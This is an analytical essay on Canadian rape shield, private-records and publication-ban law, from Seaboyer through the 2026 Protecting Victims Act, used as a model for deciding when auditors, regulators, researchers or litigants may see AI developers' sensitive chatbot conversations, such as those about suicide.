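# Rape shield laws, publication bans and AI audits: when may sensitive user records be withheld?

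## What the shield laws protect and what AI auditors ask for

Rape shield laws limit what a person accused of sexual assault may obtain, use in court or publish about the complainant, the person who says the assault happened. Canada has an elaborate set of them, but an accused person can still ask for a complainant's private records, including therapy notes. If the request meets a legal threshold, a judge may read the records in private and release some or all of them, on conditions. The rules can keep evidence from the defence, and Canadian courts and legislators have argued over this since the early 1990s.

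Developers of AI chatbots hold similarly intimate records, and various outsiders want to see them. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a chatbot made suicidal users worse. The obvious method is to read how the chatbot replied when users discussed suicide, but those users never agreed to let an auditor read their conversations. Should the developer hand the conversations over, and if so, to whom, in what form and on whose decision?

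OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put that at about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. By February 2026, OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would give about 1.35 million people.

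OpenAI measured all this itself, and warned that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also estimated that an updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians it consulted on mental health conversations agreed only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. An outsider who wanted to check the 65% figure would have good reason to ask for the conversations, and single messages probably would not be enough. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate chat.

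### Why look at sexual assault law

Judges in sexual assault cases rule on requests much like an AI auditor's, in which someone with a serious reason to look wants an intimate record about a person who is not a party to the case and has not consented. Canada's Parliament created a separate procedure for these requests. According to *Production of Third-Party Records*, a chapter in a Canadian legal text, prosecutors in most criminal cases must disclose personal records they already hold about a victim or witness, but in sexual offence cases the accused must apply for them. A companion chapter, *Cross-Examination on Private Records*, says the aim is to intrude on complainants' privacy only as far as a fair trial requires.

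The worry also extends to people other than the complainant in a given case. If they learn that a counsellor's notes can reach the person they accuse, some may stop confiding in counsellors or stop reporting assaults. Justice Canada's *Bill C-46*, a review of older case law, cites a survey in which survivors were unwilling to risk having personal information used against them and felt that the intrusion had affected their counselling. These responses describe a harm but do not measure how many people avoid counselling or reporting because of it. The same review mentions doctors in Vancouver who found that reporting to police fell steadily between 1993 and 1997, but they did not link the fall to requests for records.

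The comparison may fail, because an auditor is not an accused person and a chatbot user is not a complainant. The Canadian rules are useful first for the distinctions they contain.

### The people in the trial

A Canadian criminal trial has two parties, the prosecutor (the Crown) and the accused. The complainant is a witness. Justice Canada's *Victims' Rights in Canada* (2016) states that a victim is not a party, though the victim's testimony is a very important part of the Crown's case. The prosecutor is not the complainant's lawyer either. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *5.6 Victims of Crime* requires federal prosecutors to tell victims at the outset that the prosecutor does not represent them and may present evidence that favours the accused.

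When the defence asks for somebody's medical file, neither party has the job of representing the person in it. Parliament therefore lets complainants appear at the hearing on their records, with a lawyer if they want one, but they don't have to testify there. An outside record holder, such as a therapist, hospital or school, can also appear. The judge decides whether to grant the request.

At this hearing, the accused has a constitutional right to make full answer and defence. Justice Canada's *Section 7*, a guide to the part of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that protects life, liberty and security of the person, explains what this right includes. The accused must be able to call the evidence that a defence needs and to challenge the prosecution's evidence, including by cross-examining its witnesses. The accused must also receive disclosure of the relevant information that the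 Crown holds. But a judge can exclude relevant evidence that is unduly prejudicial or likely to distort the fact-finding, and in *R v Mills* the Supreme Court of Canada upheld limits on access to complainants' records.

### Three rules that people run together

The sexual history rule, section 276 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), forbids inferring from a complainant's other sexual activity that they were more likely to have consented this time or are less worthy of belief. The defence can introduce evidence of such activity for another purpose only if it concerns specific instances, is relevant to an issue at trial, and has significant value as proof. The danger of prejudice to the proper administration of justice must not substantially outweigh that value. The prosecutor also needs a ruling, but on a different test. The prosecutor's evidence need not have significant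 value as proof, but the judge must exclude it if the danger of prejudice outweighs that value at all. Sexual messages count as sexual activity, and since 2026 sexual inactivity does too.

The records regime, which Parliament rewrote in the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), covers private documents whether or not they concern sex. A "record" is anything containing personal information in which someone can reasonably expect privacy, such as a diary, a school file or a social services file. A "therapeutic record" is one that a legally entitled health professional produced in the course of treatment, therapy or counselling. The regime governs whether the accused may obtain such documents and whether any the accused already has may go before the court.

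Under section 486.4 of the *Criminal Code* as it stood in April 2026, a judge could impose a publication ban forbidding anyone to publish information that might identify the complainant, and had to do so if the complainant or the prosecutor asked. The ban does not limit the court's own access to information. Nor does it cover disclosure in the course of the administration of justice, or complainants who choose to speak about themselves. According to the Government of Canada (2024), one of its purposes is to encourage victims to report sexual offences.

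In a Canadian sexual assault trial, the accused does not get therapy records by default but can ask for them. Since July 2026, the test has been stricter for therapeutic records. The accused must show that they contain evidence that could raise a reasonable doubt about guilt, while other records need only be likely to be relevant and necessary in the interests of justice. A complainant can also agree to let the prosecutor hand records over.

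In a study of the older law that Justice Canada summarises, the law professor Karen Busby found that defendants obtained disclosure of records in about half of the cases she reviewed, both before and after Parliament created the regime in 1997. She could not tell from these cases how often defence lawyers apply for records, and her finding is weak evidence of the disclosure rate under the 2026 threshold.

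### Obtaining, reading, using, publishing

The three rules involve four different acts that people often lump together as "access": obtaining a record, reading it, using it as evidence and publishing it. Permission for one does not include permission for the next.

An accused person who wants a counsellor's notes applies in writing to the trial judge and serves a subpoena on the counsellor. After a closed hearing, the judge decides whether to order the counsellor to hand the notes to the court. If so, the judge then reads them without either party present and decides whether the accused may have them. Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), a plain-language guide to the new law, calls this a two-stage judicial review.

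If the judge refuses to release the notes to the defence, the court normally keeps them in a sealed package until any appeal is over and then returns them. If the judge releases them, he or she can have passages removed, forbid copies, or let the defence see the notes only at the court's offices. The accused needs a separate ruling on admissibility to put the notes before the jury, and may not get it. Throughout, nobody may publish the contents of the application or what people said at the closed hearings.

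| Act | Sexual history rule | Records regime | Publication ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Does not govern it | Judge's order needed | Does not govern it |
| Reading | Does not govern it | Judge first, then perhaps the accused | Does not govern it |
| Using as evidence | Judge's ruling needed | Judge's ruling needed | Leaves the court free |
| Publishing | Covers the application and hearing | Covers the application and hearing | Covers the complainant's identity |

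Under archived Canadian *Guidelines* on publication bans, even a member of the public may view and photocopy a court record, but may not publish the details that the ban covers.

### What developers hold, and for how long

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded the documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. The policies date from May 2025, but the researchers also took into account a later change at Anthropic.

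These six companies mainly hold users' conversations with chatbots, including both the users' messages and the chatbots' replies. They also hold account details, uploaded files, voice recordings and, at some companies, data from other products. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also let their chatbots store information about a user and use it in later conversations. Microsoft's Copilot did this by default, with details such as the user's name, interests and goals. At least four of the six companies accepted users aged 13 to 18, so an auditor reading conversations about suicide would probably read some teenagers' conversations.

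Retention periods varied widely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google detached it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Meta set no fixed limit. King and colleagues write that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their comparison table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Perhaps the table leaves out chats that a company sets aside for a special purpose. The discrepancy matters here because an auditor looking for harm would most want the conversations that a safety team has set aside.

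A chat can also reveal more than a form that records the same fact. King and colleagues give the example of HIV, where a conversation may disclose both that a person has the virus and how they caught it. Even with the name removed, the remaining details may identify the person.

Developers create records about users as well. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger in a user's conversations, for ChatGPT to use later. The company keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. They resemble case notes more than transcripts, and an auditor might want them both as evidence about the user and to check them for mistakes.

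### Who asks to see them

Internal reviewers don't need to request records, because their employer already has them. OpenAI, for instance, analysed messages on its consumer plans for *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). In some internal reviews, people who are strangers to the users read their private chats. Google warns users not to type anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite a news report in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

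Contracted auditors are outsiders, but the developer hires them and can set by contract what they read and what they may publish. The more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI with its 2025 update had a fairly similar role. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated responses, and advised on the approach, and OpenAI reported the results.

A regulator can use its legal powers instead of waiting for an invitation. Data protection authorities around the world opened inquiries after ChatGPT's launch, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no such privacy action against a large chatbot developer.

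Independent researchers usually have no contract and no power to compel disclosure, and unlike the others, they normally intend to publish. King and colleagues, for example, worked from the policies that companies post for customers. They could not learn from these policies how any developer stores chats or when it separates them from users' identities.

Litigants can ask a court to order the other side to hand over records as evidence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, with more cases on the way. Both sides in such cases request records. OpenAI acknowledged that the cases involve private information and promised to seek only what is relevant to the specific allegations. A plaintiff who sues over their own conversations is asking for a record about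 themself, but to show that the chatbot treated other users the same way, they would need the conversations of people who are not parties to the case.

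## How Canada's Supreme Court limited the defence: Seaboyer to J.J.

Anyone who wants another person's private records usually has to argue that they are relevant without having read them. A judge in a sexual assault case therefore risks letting the accused read the complainant's therapy notes for no good reason, or withholding records that could keep an innocent person out of prison.

Six decisions between 1991 and 2022 set most of the limits on how far a shield law may restrict the defence. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law that gave judges almost no discretion to admit useful evidence. It later upheld three laws that gave judges that discretion, although each made the defence's work harder.

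### Seaboyer and the two forbidden inferences

Before 1991, section 276 of the Criminal Code barred evidence of a complainant's sexual activity with anyone but the accused, with three exceptions. The defence could answer sexual history that the prosecution had raised, show that a different man had had sex with the complainant on the occasion in question, or use sexual activity on that same occasion to support a claim that the accused believed she consented. Any other evidence of this kind had to be excluded, even if the judge saw that it pointed to innocence.

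The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Seaboyer and Gayme* (1991) dealt with two unrelated prosecutions. Steven Seaboyer and Nigel Gayme had each tried to raise a complainant's other sexual conduct at the preliminary inquiry, the hearing that decides whether a case goes to trial. Seaboyer wanted to suggest another cause for bruises that the prosecution relied on. The judges at both inquiries refused. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the ban on such evidence violated the right to a fair trial. They still sent both men to trial because a judge at a preliminary inquiry has no power to decide whether a law is constitutional.

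Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, gave examples of what the law would shut out. In an Oregon case, a father accused of sexual acts with his young daughter wanted to argue that she had accused him out of anger because he had discovered and stopped a sexual relationship between her and her brother. Section 276 would have kept the jury from hearing about the relationship, and the defence makes little sense without that evidence. She also noted that jurors may believe a child's account because it contains details a child should not know, so the accused may need to show that the child could have learned them somewhere else.

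The majority accepted the law's purpose. Evidence of a woman's other sexual activity had long encouraged jurors to draw the two inferences, about consent and about credibility, that the sexual history rule now forbids. Canadian lawyers call them the "twin myths", and the majority agreed that neither has a place in a trial. Someone who agreed to sex with one person last month has not agreed to it with another now, and sexual experience has no bearing on honesty. But section 276 excluded evidence because of its subject, regardless of what it was meant to prove. The father's evidence, for example, was about sexual activity, but he wanted to use it to prove a motive to lie.

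The Court therefore told judges to consider the purpose of the evidence. It also favoured the accused by letting judges exclude relevant defence evidence only if its prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The Court left in place section 277, which bars the use of sexual reputation evidence to attack or support a complainant's credibility. McLachlin saw no logical connection between a woman's sexual reputation and whether she tells the truth.

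Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé, joined by Justice Charles Gonthier, would have kept the ban. She thought that the evidence it excluded was almost always irrelevant, and that judges given more discretion in the past had used it to let the same stereotypes back in. Her concern remained relevant because the Court repeatedly answered objections in later cases by pointing to judges' discretion.

Parliament passed a new section 276 in 1992. It expressly forbids the two inferences, covers the complainant's sexual activity with the accused as well as with other people, and uses a balancing test close to the one in *Seaboyer*. To introduce evidence of this activity, the accused has to apply in writing, with details, and persuade a judge at a closed hearing.

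Darrach, a man accused of sexually assaulting a former girlfriend, challenged this version in *R. v. Darrach* (2000). He wanted to use their earlier sexual relationship to support a claim that he had honestly but mistakenly believed she consented. He filed a sworn statement but refused to answer questions about it, and the trial judge excluded the evidence. Darrach argued that the procedure forced him to reveal his defence and testify against himself. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that nobody compels an accused person to apply and that a judge can't assess the evidence if the other side has no chance to test it. The Court also made the test fairly easy to meet. Gonthier, who had dissented in *Seaboyer*, wrote for the Court that "significant" value means only that the evidence is not too trifling to help raise a reasonable doubt.

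### O'Connor and Carosella: files that someone else holds

An accused person who wants to raise a complainant's sexual history usually knows something about it already, but he may know only that a counselling file exists. Soon after the Court set out the prosecutor's duty of disclosure in *R. v. Stinchcombe* (1991), defence lawyers began to ask frequently for records that neither the prosecutor nor the police had, particularly in sexual assault cases, according to *Production of Third-Party Records*.

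No statute covered these requests, so the Supreme Court set out a procedure in *R. v. O'Connor* (1995). Hubert O'Connor, a Catholic bishop, faced charges of sexual offences against women he had known in the 1960s, when he ran a residential school for Indigenous children in British Columbia. His lawyers had obtained an order for the complainants' medical, counselling and school records.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mills* (1999) later reviewed the *O'Connor* procedure in detail. At the first stage, the accused had to show that the file was "likely relevant", meaning there was a reasonable possibility that it would help to prove something about an issue at trial or about a witness's competence to testify. The *O'Connor* majority didn't consider this a heavy burden and wanted it mainly to stop fanciful or obstructive requests. But it was higher than the standard for files in the prosecutor's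 hands, which the accused can have if they may be useful to the defence. The majority set the higher standard because outside record holders have no duty to help the defence and the state has not used their files to build its case. If the accused met the test, the judge read the file and weighed the accused's need for it against the complainant's privacy.

All nine judges accepted the "likely relevant" test, but they split five to four over what else the accused should have to show before a judge opened the file. The majority would not weigh privacy at that stage, because neither the judge nor the accused yet knew what the file contained. L'Heureux-Dubé and three others wanted the judge to weigh the benefits of reading it against the harm to the complainant's privacy and equality. She also thought therapy records would rarely be relevant, but the majority disagreed.

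According to Justice Canada's summary of his criticism, the law professor Bruce Feldthusen wrote that the Court might as well have given judges the files automatically. Witnesses later supported him, telling a parliamentary committee that judges commonly received the files once someone applied.

A crisis centre in Windsor, Ontario, tried to protect its clients by shredding its files on cases involving the police before any court could demand them. In 1992 a woman went there for advice about bringing charges against a former teacher, Nick Carosella, over events in 1964. A social worker interviewed her for nearly two hours and took notes. Carosella's lawyers later asked for the file and the complainant agreed to release it, but the centre had already shredded the notes.

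In *R. v. Carosella* (1997), five of the nine judges restored an order that permanently halted the prosecution. They held that the notes would have met the *O'Connor* test, so destroying them had denied Carosella full answer and defence, and that he did not have to show what they would have proved. The four dissenters pointed out that nobody could know whether the notes would have helped him, and they wanted proof of real harm to the defence before a court ended a case. Because of the centre's policy, the complainant did not get a trial, although she had been willing to let the defence see the notes. The Court seems to have become more cautious soon afterwards. In *Mills* it relied on *R. v. La*, another 1997 decision, for the rule that an accused who complains of lost evidence must show actual prejudice.

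### What Parliament changed in 1997

The federal justice minister had started consulting on private records in June 1994, after a meeting with national women's groups, and the consultation continued after *O'Connor*. According to Justice Canada, women's groups and the Canadian Mental Health Association supported the bill at parliamentary committee hearings in March 1997 but asked for changes, while two associations of defence lawyers opposed it. Opponents argued that the defence needs records to test credibility because a significant share of sexual assault allegations are untrue, but their evidence for that claim was anecdotal. They also argued that the large number of cases in the courts showed that complainants were not reluctant to report. Statistics Canada's figures, however, showed low reporting rates.

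The 1997 law kept the two stages of *O'Connor* but moved much closer to the minority's view of what should happen at each stage. Parliament replaced that law in 2026.

| | *O'Connor* majority | *O'Connor* minority | 1997 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accused must show before the judge reads the file | Likely relevance | Likely relevance, and that the benefits of the judge reading it outweigh the harms | Likely relevance, and that the judge's reading is necessary in the interests of justice |
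| Does privacy count before the judge reads it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Society's interest in the reporting of sexual offences | Relevant but not paramount | A factor | A factor |
| Society's interest in complainants getting treatment | Not listed | Not listed | A factor |
| Effect on the integrity of the trial | Better left to the ruling on admissibility | A factor | A factor |

Parliament also listed eleven assertions that do not establish likely relevance on their own. An accused could not get a file before the judge just by saying that it exists, concerns therapy, might contain an earlier inconsistent statement or might bear on the complainant's credibility.

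The accused also had to apply for records that the prosecutor already had, unless the complainant had expressly given up the protection. The prosecutor had to tell the accused that such a record existed, without revealing its contents.

### Mills: rights that define each other

The law changed during Brian Mills's case. He faced charges of sexually assaulting L.C. in July 1995, when she was 13. In October 1996, on the day set for his trial, the prosecutor gave the defence a second statement from her, which his lawyers said was more serious than her first. They asked for her records from a counselling organisation, and the judge, following *O'Connor*, ordered the release of some of them. In May 1997 they asked for more records, from a psychiatrist and a child and adolescent services association. Two days later the judge told them that the new law had come into force that week.

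The judge then struck down the whole scheme, before Mills had applied for any records under it. L.C. took the case to the Supreme Court herself, because Canadian law lets non-parties seek permission to appeal such orders. No judge had refused Mills a record under the new rules, so the Court had to test them against hypothetical cases that could reasonably arise.

Seven of the eight judges who decided the appeal upheld the law in full. McLachlin and Justice Frank Iacobucci, who had taken opposite sides on this question in *O'Connor*, wrote the reasons together.

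Courts can weigh competing interests under two sections of the Canadian Charter. Under section 1, once a court finds that a law limits a right, the government has to justify the limit. Section 7 allows the state to take away someone's liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". There, the court weighs interests to decide how far the right itself extends, and the person challenging the law has to prove that it violates the right.

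The majority settled the dispute under section 7. The right to full answer and defence is a principle of fundamental justice, and so is the protection against unreasonable search and seizure, which covers private records. Neither right can be so broad that it cancels the other, so the Court defined each in light of the other, and both in light of the Charter's guarantee of equality.

In practice, this meant the government never had to justify the law. If the right to full answer and defence never included automatic access to a complainant's therapy file, a law that makes the accused apply for the file doesn't limit that right. The Supreme Court of Canada found support for this in older limits on the defence. An accused has never had a right to irrelevant evidence, or to hearsay merely because it helps him. Police informers can stay anonymous unless the accused's innocence is at stake. The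 majority added that a trial must also be fair in the eyes of the complainant and the community, and that the accused isn't entitled to the most favourable procedure imaginable.

The judges held that an accused must get a record, however private, if he cannot make full answer and defence without it. They tied this to the danger of convicting the innocent and cited Donald Marshall Jr., whom a Nova Scotia court had wrongly convicted of murder. An inquiry found that the prosecution's failure to disclose earlier, inconsistent statements had played a key part in that case. But an accused has no right to information that would only distort the search for truth, for instance by encouraging a jury to distrust anyone who has seen a psychiatrist. Most requests fall between these extremes, and the judge must then weigh how much the record might prove against how personal it is and how much a relationship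 such as therapy depends on keeping it confidential.

The majority held that the prospect of disclosure can threaten a complainant's mental integrity by undermining therapy. The Charter protects mental integrity as part of the security of the person, so the majority treated the harm as more than embarrassment.

They also quoted the law professor Karen Busby on people about whom institutions keep extensive records, such as Aboriginal women, women with disabilities, and women who have been in prison or had dealings with child welfare agencies. The defence has more files to search for these women, so a rule that makes records easy to get exposes them more than other complainants, even if its wording is the same for everyone.

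The law survived because it gave judges discretion. The majority read the broad phrase "necessary in the interests of justice" in a way that protects the accused. Refusing him a document that the constitution entitles him to could never be in the interests of justice, so a judge who applies the law properly will not do it. Courts presume that Parliament meant to act constitutionally, and when a provision has two possible meanings they choose the one that keeps it valid.

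This reasoning is somewhat circular, since it upholds the law by assuming that judges will apply it constitutionally. But the discretion did distinguish this law from the one in *Seaboyer*, under which judges had no power to admit evidence even when they could see that it mattered.

The majority also deferred to Parliament on the facts. Parliament had heard many submissions that judges were routinely getting private files under the *O'Connor* rules, which the Court could not have known when it wrote those rules. The majority acknowledged that few statistics existed at the time, but thought Parliament could give the submissions whatever weight it saw fit.

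### Asking for a record that the defence has not seen

Mills accepted that he should have to show likely relevance. He objected to the extra step, in which the judge weighs a record's usefulness against its privacy before the judge or the accused has read it. The accused has to explain why the record matters without knowing what it contains, and the judge has to mostly guess at both its usefulness and its privacy. The *O'Connor* majority had left privacy out of the first stage for this reason.

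The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the law must not put an accused in a Catch-22, but it thought he had more sources of information than Mills suggested. He has the prosecution's disclosure, can question its witnesses at the preliminary inquiry and at trial, and can call his own witnesses and experts. The type of record is also informative. People expect far more privacy in counselling notes than in school attendance records. Counselling notes may also be less reliable as an account of events, because a counsellor often records feelings rather than verbatim statements, and the client may never check the notes.

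The majority also read the list of eleven assertions narrowly. An accused may still argue that a file probably contains an inconsistent statement if he can point to something specific in the case that suggests it. At this stage, the judge only has to take the factors into account as far as possible and need not reach a firm conclusion on every one.

If the judge is still unsure whether the accused needs the record, the judge should read it. This is probably the most important part of the reply, because it resolves doubt against the complainant but limits the loss of privacy to one more person, a judge, seeing the file. The accused gets the record only if the judge decides at the second stage that he should.

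The reply works better for some defendants than for others. If a complainant testifies that she first remembered an assault during therapy, the defence has a specific reason to ask for the therapist's notes. But if the notes record that she once named a different attacker, and nobody mentions this in court, the defence may never learn enough to ask for them. The defence has also had fewer opportunities to find out since 2019, when Parliament abolished preliminary inquiries for offences with a maximum sentence of less than 14 years, including the basic offence of sexual assault against an adult.

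Private reading also depends on the judge noticing what would help the defence. In interviews that Justice Canada cites, judges were generally very uncomfortable with the task. One complained of having no guidelines and of reading "in the dark". Neither side knows what the judge has read, and if something comes up later in the trial, the judge can't stop to check the file again.

### Lamer's partial dissent

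Chief Justice Antonio Lamer agreed with the majority about records held by therapists, hospitals and other third parties, but disagreed about records the prosecutor already had.

He argued that the law should presume a complainant's therapy records are relevant when prosecutors have them, because prosecutors do not normally collect such records unless they have some bearing on the case. The 1997 scheme reversed this presumption by making the accused prove the relevance of a document that the prosecutor had read and the accused had not. Being told that the record existed did not help him much. He also had to meet a higher standard than the one for other material in the prosecutor's file.

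Lamer's modest remedy would have required the prosecutor to show that the record was irrelevant or privileged. If the prosecutor failed and the judge found the other requirements met, the judge would have reviewed the record before deciding whether the accused could have it. He thought this would remove a serious obstacle for the defence and leave complainants with most of their protection.

The majority conceded that the prosecutor could have documents the accused never sees, but held that the trial was still fair as long as the accused could get everything he needed for full answer and defence. They also held that a record doesn't lose its privacy once the prosecutor has it. The police may have taken it with a search warrant, without the complainant's knowledge, and people can reasonably expect information to stay with those they gave it to and to be used for the purpose they gave it for.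 The majority added that a prosecutor, unlike the accused, must consider the interests of third parties and the public.

Lamer has the stronger argument on relevance, since the majority never really explains why a prosecutor would hold a therapy file unrelated to the case. But the dispute affected relatively few applications. *Third Party Records*, by McDonald, Pashang and Ndegwa, reviewed decisions from July 2003 to 2010 and found that the prosecutor held the records in only 6 of 82 cases, not counting 11 in which several parties held them.

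### How often applications succeeded

*Mills* left trial judges much discretion, and three reviews published by Canada's justice department give some idea of how they used it. For the earliest, researchers searched the legal database QuickLaw for every decision on a records application between December 1999, just after *Mills*, and June 2003. They found 48, of which 40 decided whether anyone should get the records. The judges refused outright in 15 cases and ordered the records brought to court in 25. The defence then received some or all of the records in 14 of those 25 cases. The other 11 had no reported ruling after the records went to the judge.

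McDonald and colleagues continued the series to 2010. Jacuk and Hassan's *Third Party Records*, a later article with the same main title, continued it from 2011 to May 2017.

| Review | Period | Cases | Defence got some or all | Refused | Unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Canada | Dec 1999 to June 2003 | 40 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| McDonald and colleagues | July 2003 to 2010 | 82 | 25 | 41 | 16 |
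| Jacuk and Hassan | 2011 to May 2017 | 91 | 27 | 45 | 19 |

The defence is known to have received records in 30 to 35% of cases. Excluding cases with no clear outcome, the share is 48% in the first period and 38% in the other two. Jacuk and Hassan conclude that judges granted applications about as often as they denied them, 46 to 45, but they count an application as granted even where only the judge is known to have seen the records. When the defence did receive records, they were often edited. Only 4 of the 25 successful applications between 2003 and 2010 led to full disclosure.

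These figures describe published decisions, which may not be typical. Canadian judges usually give such rulings orally, and nobody transcribes them unless someone asks. The first review found no decisions from Quebec, although the database held 65,000 cases from that province. About 70% of the cases in the most recent review came from Ontario. The reviews also leave out cases where a lawyer decided that an application was not worth making. The reviews are good evidence that the law did not work as a blanket bar, but much weaker evidence of any particular defendant's odds.

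Jacuk and Hassan also compared complainants who had a lawyer with those who did not. Judges granted 16 of 40 applications against complainants with a lawyer and 15 of 37 against those without one, or about 40% in each group. The sample is too small to show that lawyers make no difference, and complainants may be more likely to get a lawyer when the request is serious. In 2015, partway through the period they studied, Parliament required judges to tell complainants and record holders who take part in the hearing that they have a right to a lawyer. It also added the complainant's personal security to the interests a judge must weigh.

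Many of the complainants fit Busby's description of people with heavily documented lives. In the first review, just over three quarters of the 38 cases that gave an age involved complainants under 18. Six involved only adults, and in three of those the complainant had a developmental or cognitive delay. Social services or child welfare organisations had been involved with the complainants in 11 cases.

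The judges' reasons varied a lot. In the 39 cases from the first review where production was the issue, they mentioned the complainant's dignity and privacy 29 times, full answer and defence 28 times, and society's interest in treatment only five times. Only one judge went through every factor on Parliament's list. Justice Canada describes two rulings in which judges drew opposite conclusions from how private the records were. In *R. v. D.M.*, the judge stressed how intimate a diary is and held that the defence had not shown enough for even the court to read the complainant's diary and counselling records. In *R. v. R.B.*, the judge cited the very high expectation of privacy as the reason the court should read the records and decide what to release.

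This inconsistency matters for *Mills* because the majority had relied on judges to use their discretion well. Appeal courts later reduced the inconsistency somewhat. Prosecutors told interviewers that *R. v. Batte*, an Ontario Court of Appeal decision, had been extremely helpful in blocking weak applications, because it made clear that the defence cannot get a therapist's notes just because the complainant talked to the therapist.

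### Critics on both sides

Lise Gotell, a professor of women's studies, argued that *Mills* contradicts itself because the Court praised privacy and equality but interpreted the relevance test so that the accused's fair trial rights could override them. She predicted that judges would stop considering equality, since they have long experience with the rights of the accused but little with applying equality to a criminal trial. The first review partly supports this prediction, as only four judgments considered equality in any detail. Gotell also worried that the emphasis on privacy treats the complainant as an isolated individual and hides the unequal relationships in which sexual assault takes place. The review instead treats attention to privacy as a sign that judges understood what complainants go through at each stage of a prosecution.

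Defence lawyers and some academics objected for nearly the opposite reasons. Before *Mills*, the law professor David Paciocco argued that the 1997 law denied the accused full answer and defence and should not survive a constitutional challenge. After *Mills*, many defence lawyers asked why the Court had deferred to Parliament so readily. Justice Canada also cites the law professor Jamie Cameron, who thought the Court had in effect reversed *O'Connor* and suggested that it gave too much weight to a limited consultation that had favoured women's groups. Steve Coughlan, another commentator, saw less of a reversal and thought the judges had done their best to interpret the new law to match their earlier decision.

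Coughlan's reading fits the rule about doubt, which keeps the first stage fairly easy to pass when a record might matter. Cameron is right that the Court changed its mind about whether privacy belongs at that stage. The reviews don't show who was right about the results, because nobody outside the courtroom knows what was in the records that judges refused to release. In these statistics, a refusal that helped convict an innocent person would look the same as one that spared a complainant a pointless search.

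### J.J.: records the accused already has

The 1997 scheme covered records that the accused wanted to obtain, but Jacuk and Hassan note that it generally did not cover private records, such as a diary, that the defence had acquired without a court order. In *R. v. Shearing* (2002), for example, the Court let the leader of a spiritual group question a complainant at trial using a diary she had left behind when she moved out of his house.

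Parliament closed the gap in 2018 by requiring an accused to get a judge's permission before introducing a complainant's private record, even if he already has it. The test follows the one for sexual history. The judge first decides from the written application whether to hold a hearing. At a hearing, the complainant may take part and have a lawyer argue for her, but she cannot call evidence or question the accused. She has the same right to take part when the defence wants to raise her sexual history.

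Defendants challenged this law on grounds that had not arisen in *Mills*. They already had the evidence they wanted to use, but complained that they had to show it to the prosecutor and the complainant before questioning her, which would give a dishonest witness time to adjust her story. They also argued that the law infringed their right to silence because it made them reveal part of their defence before the prosecution had proved anything.

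In *R. v. J.J.* (2022), six of the nine judges upheld the 2018 rules in full. They held that an accused has no right to ambush a complainant with private material. If she changes her account after learning what the defence has, her earlier statement to the police will show the change, and the defence can question her about it and about what she knew beforehand. The majority also held that the rules cover a record only if it contains intimate and highly personal information that matters to the complainant's physical, psychological or emotional well-being. Messages about everyday events usually aren't covered.

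Justices Suzanne Côté, Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe dissented on the screening of records. Brown thought that surprise is sometimes the only way to expose a lie, and he warned that the law would produce wrongful convictions. The majority's reply is weakest when the complainant gave police only a brief or vague statement, because there may be little to compare her testimony with.

Rowe objected to the method the Court had used since *Mills*. The Charter guarantees a fair trial in a separate section, and he argued that courts should not use the general language of section 7 to narrow that guarantee before asking whether a law infringes it. In his view, a court should first acknowledge that the accused has lost something, then require the government to justify the loss under section 1. The government might well succeed, given how many reasons the majority in both cases gave for protecting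 complainants. But it would have to present evidence that the shield does enough good to justify the harm to the defence, whereas in *Mills* the accused had carried the burden.

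## Canada's 2026 law on therapy records

In 2026 Parliament kept the "likely relevant" test for most private records, but an accused who wants a complainant's therapy file must now meet the reasonable-doubt threshold. The Government of Canada summarizes the new test as whether the accused can show that his innocence is at stake.

Parliament made the change in Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which became law on 18 June 2026. The records rules took effect on 18 July.

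### What counts as a therapeutic record

In *R. v. Buyck* (2026), the Territorial Court of Yukon still used the old definition of a private record, which listed psychiatric, therapeutic and counselling records alongside medical files, school files and diaries. Parliament removed the first three from that list and gave them a separate definition.

An ordinary record qualifies for protection because of the private information in it, whereas a therapeutic record qualifies because of where it comes from. The definition in the Government of Canada's published text covers any record from treatment, therapy or counselling "regardless of its contents". A psychologist's note about a missed appointment therefore seems to get the stronger protection, while a diary entry about a rape gets the weaker one. A professional has to provide the therapy but apparently doesn't have to write the record, so a journal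 that a client keeps as part of treatment may also qualify.

Doctors' notes could count as either therapy records or ordinary medical records. One of the documents in *Buyck* was a doctor's "sexual assault note". It would probably still be an ordinary medical record under the new definitions, because examining a patient after an assault is not therapy.

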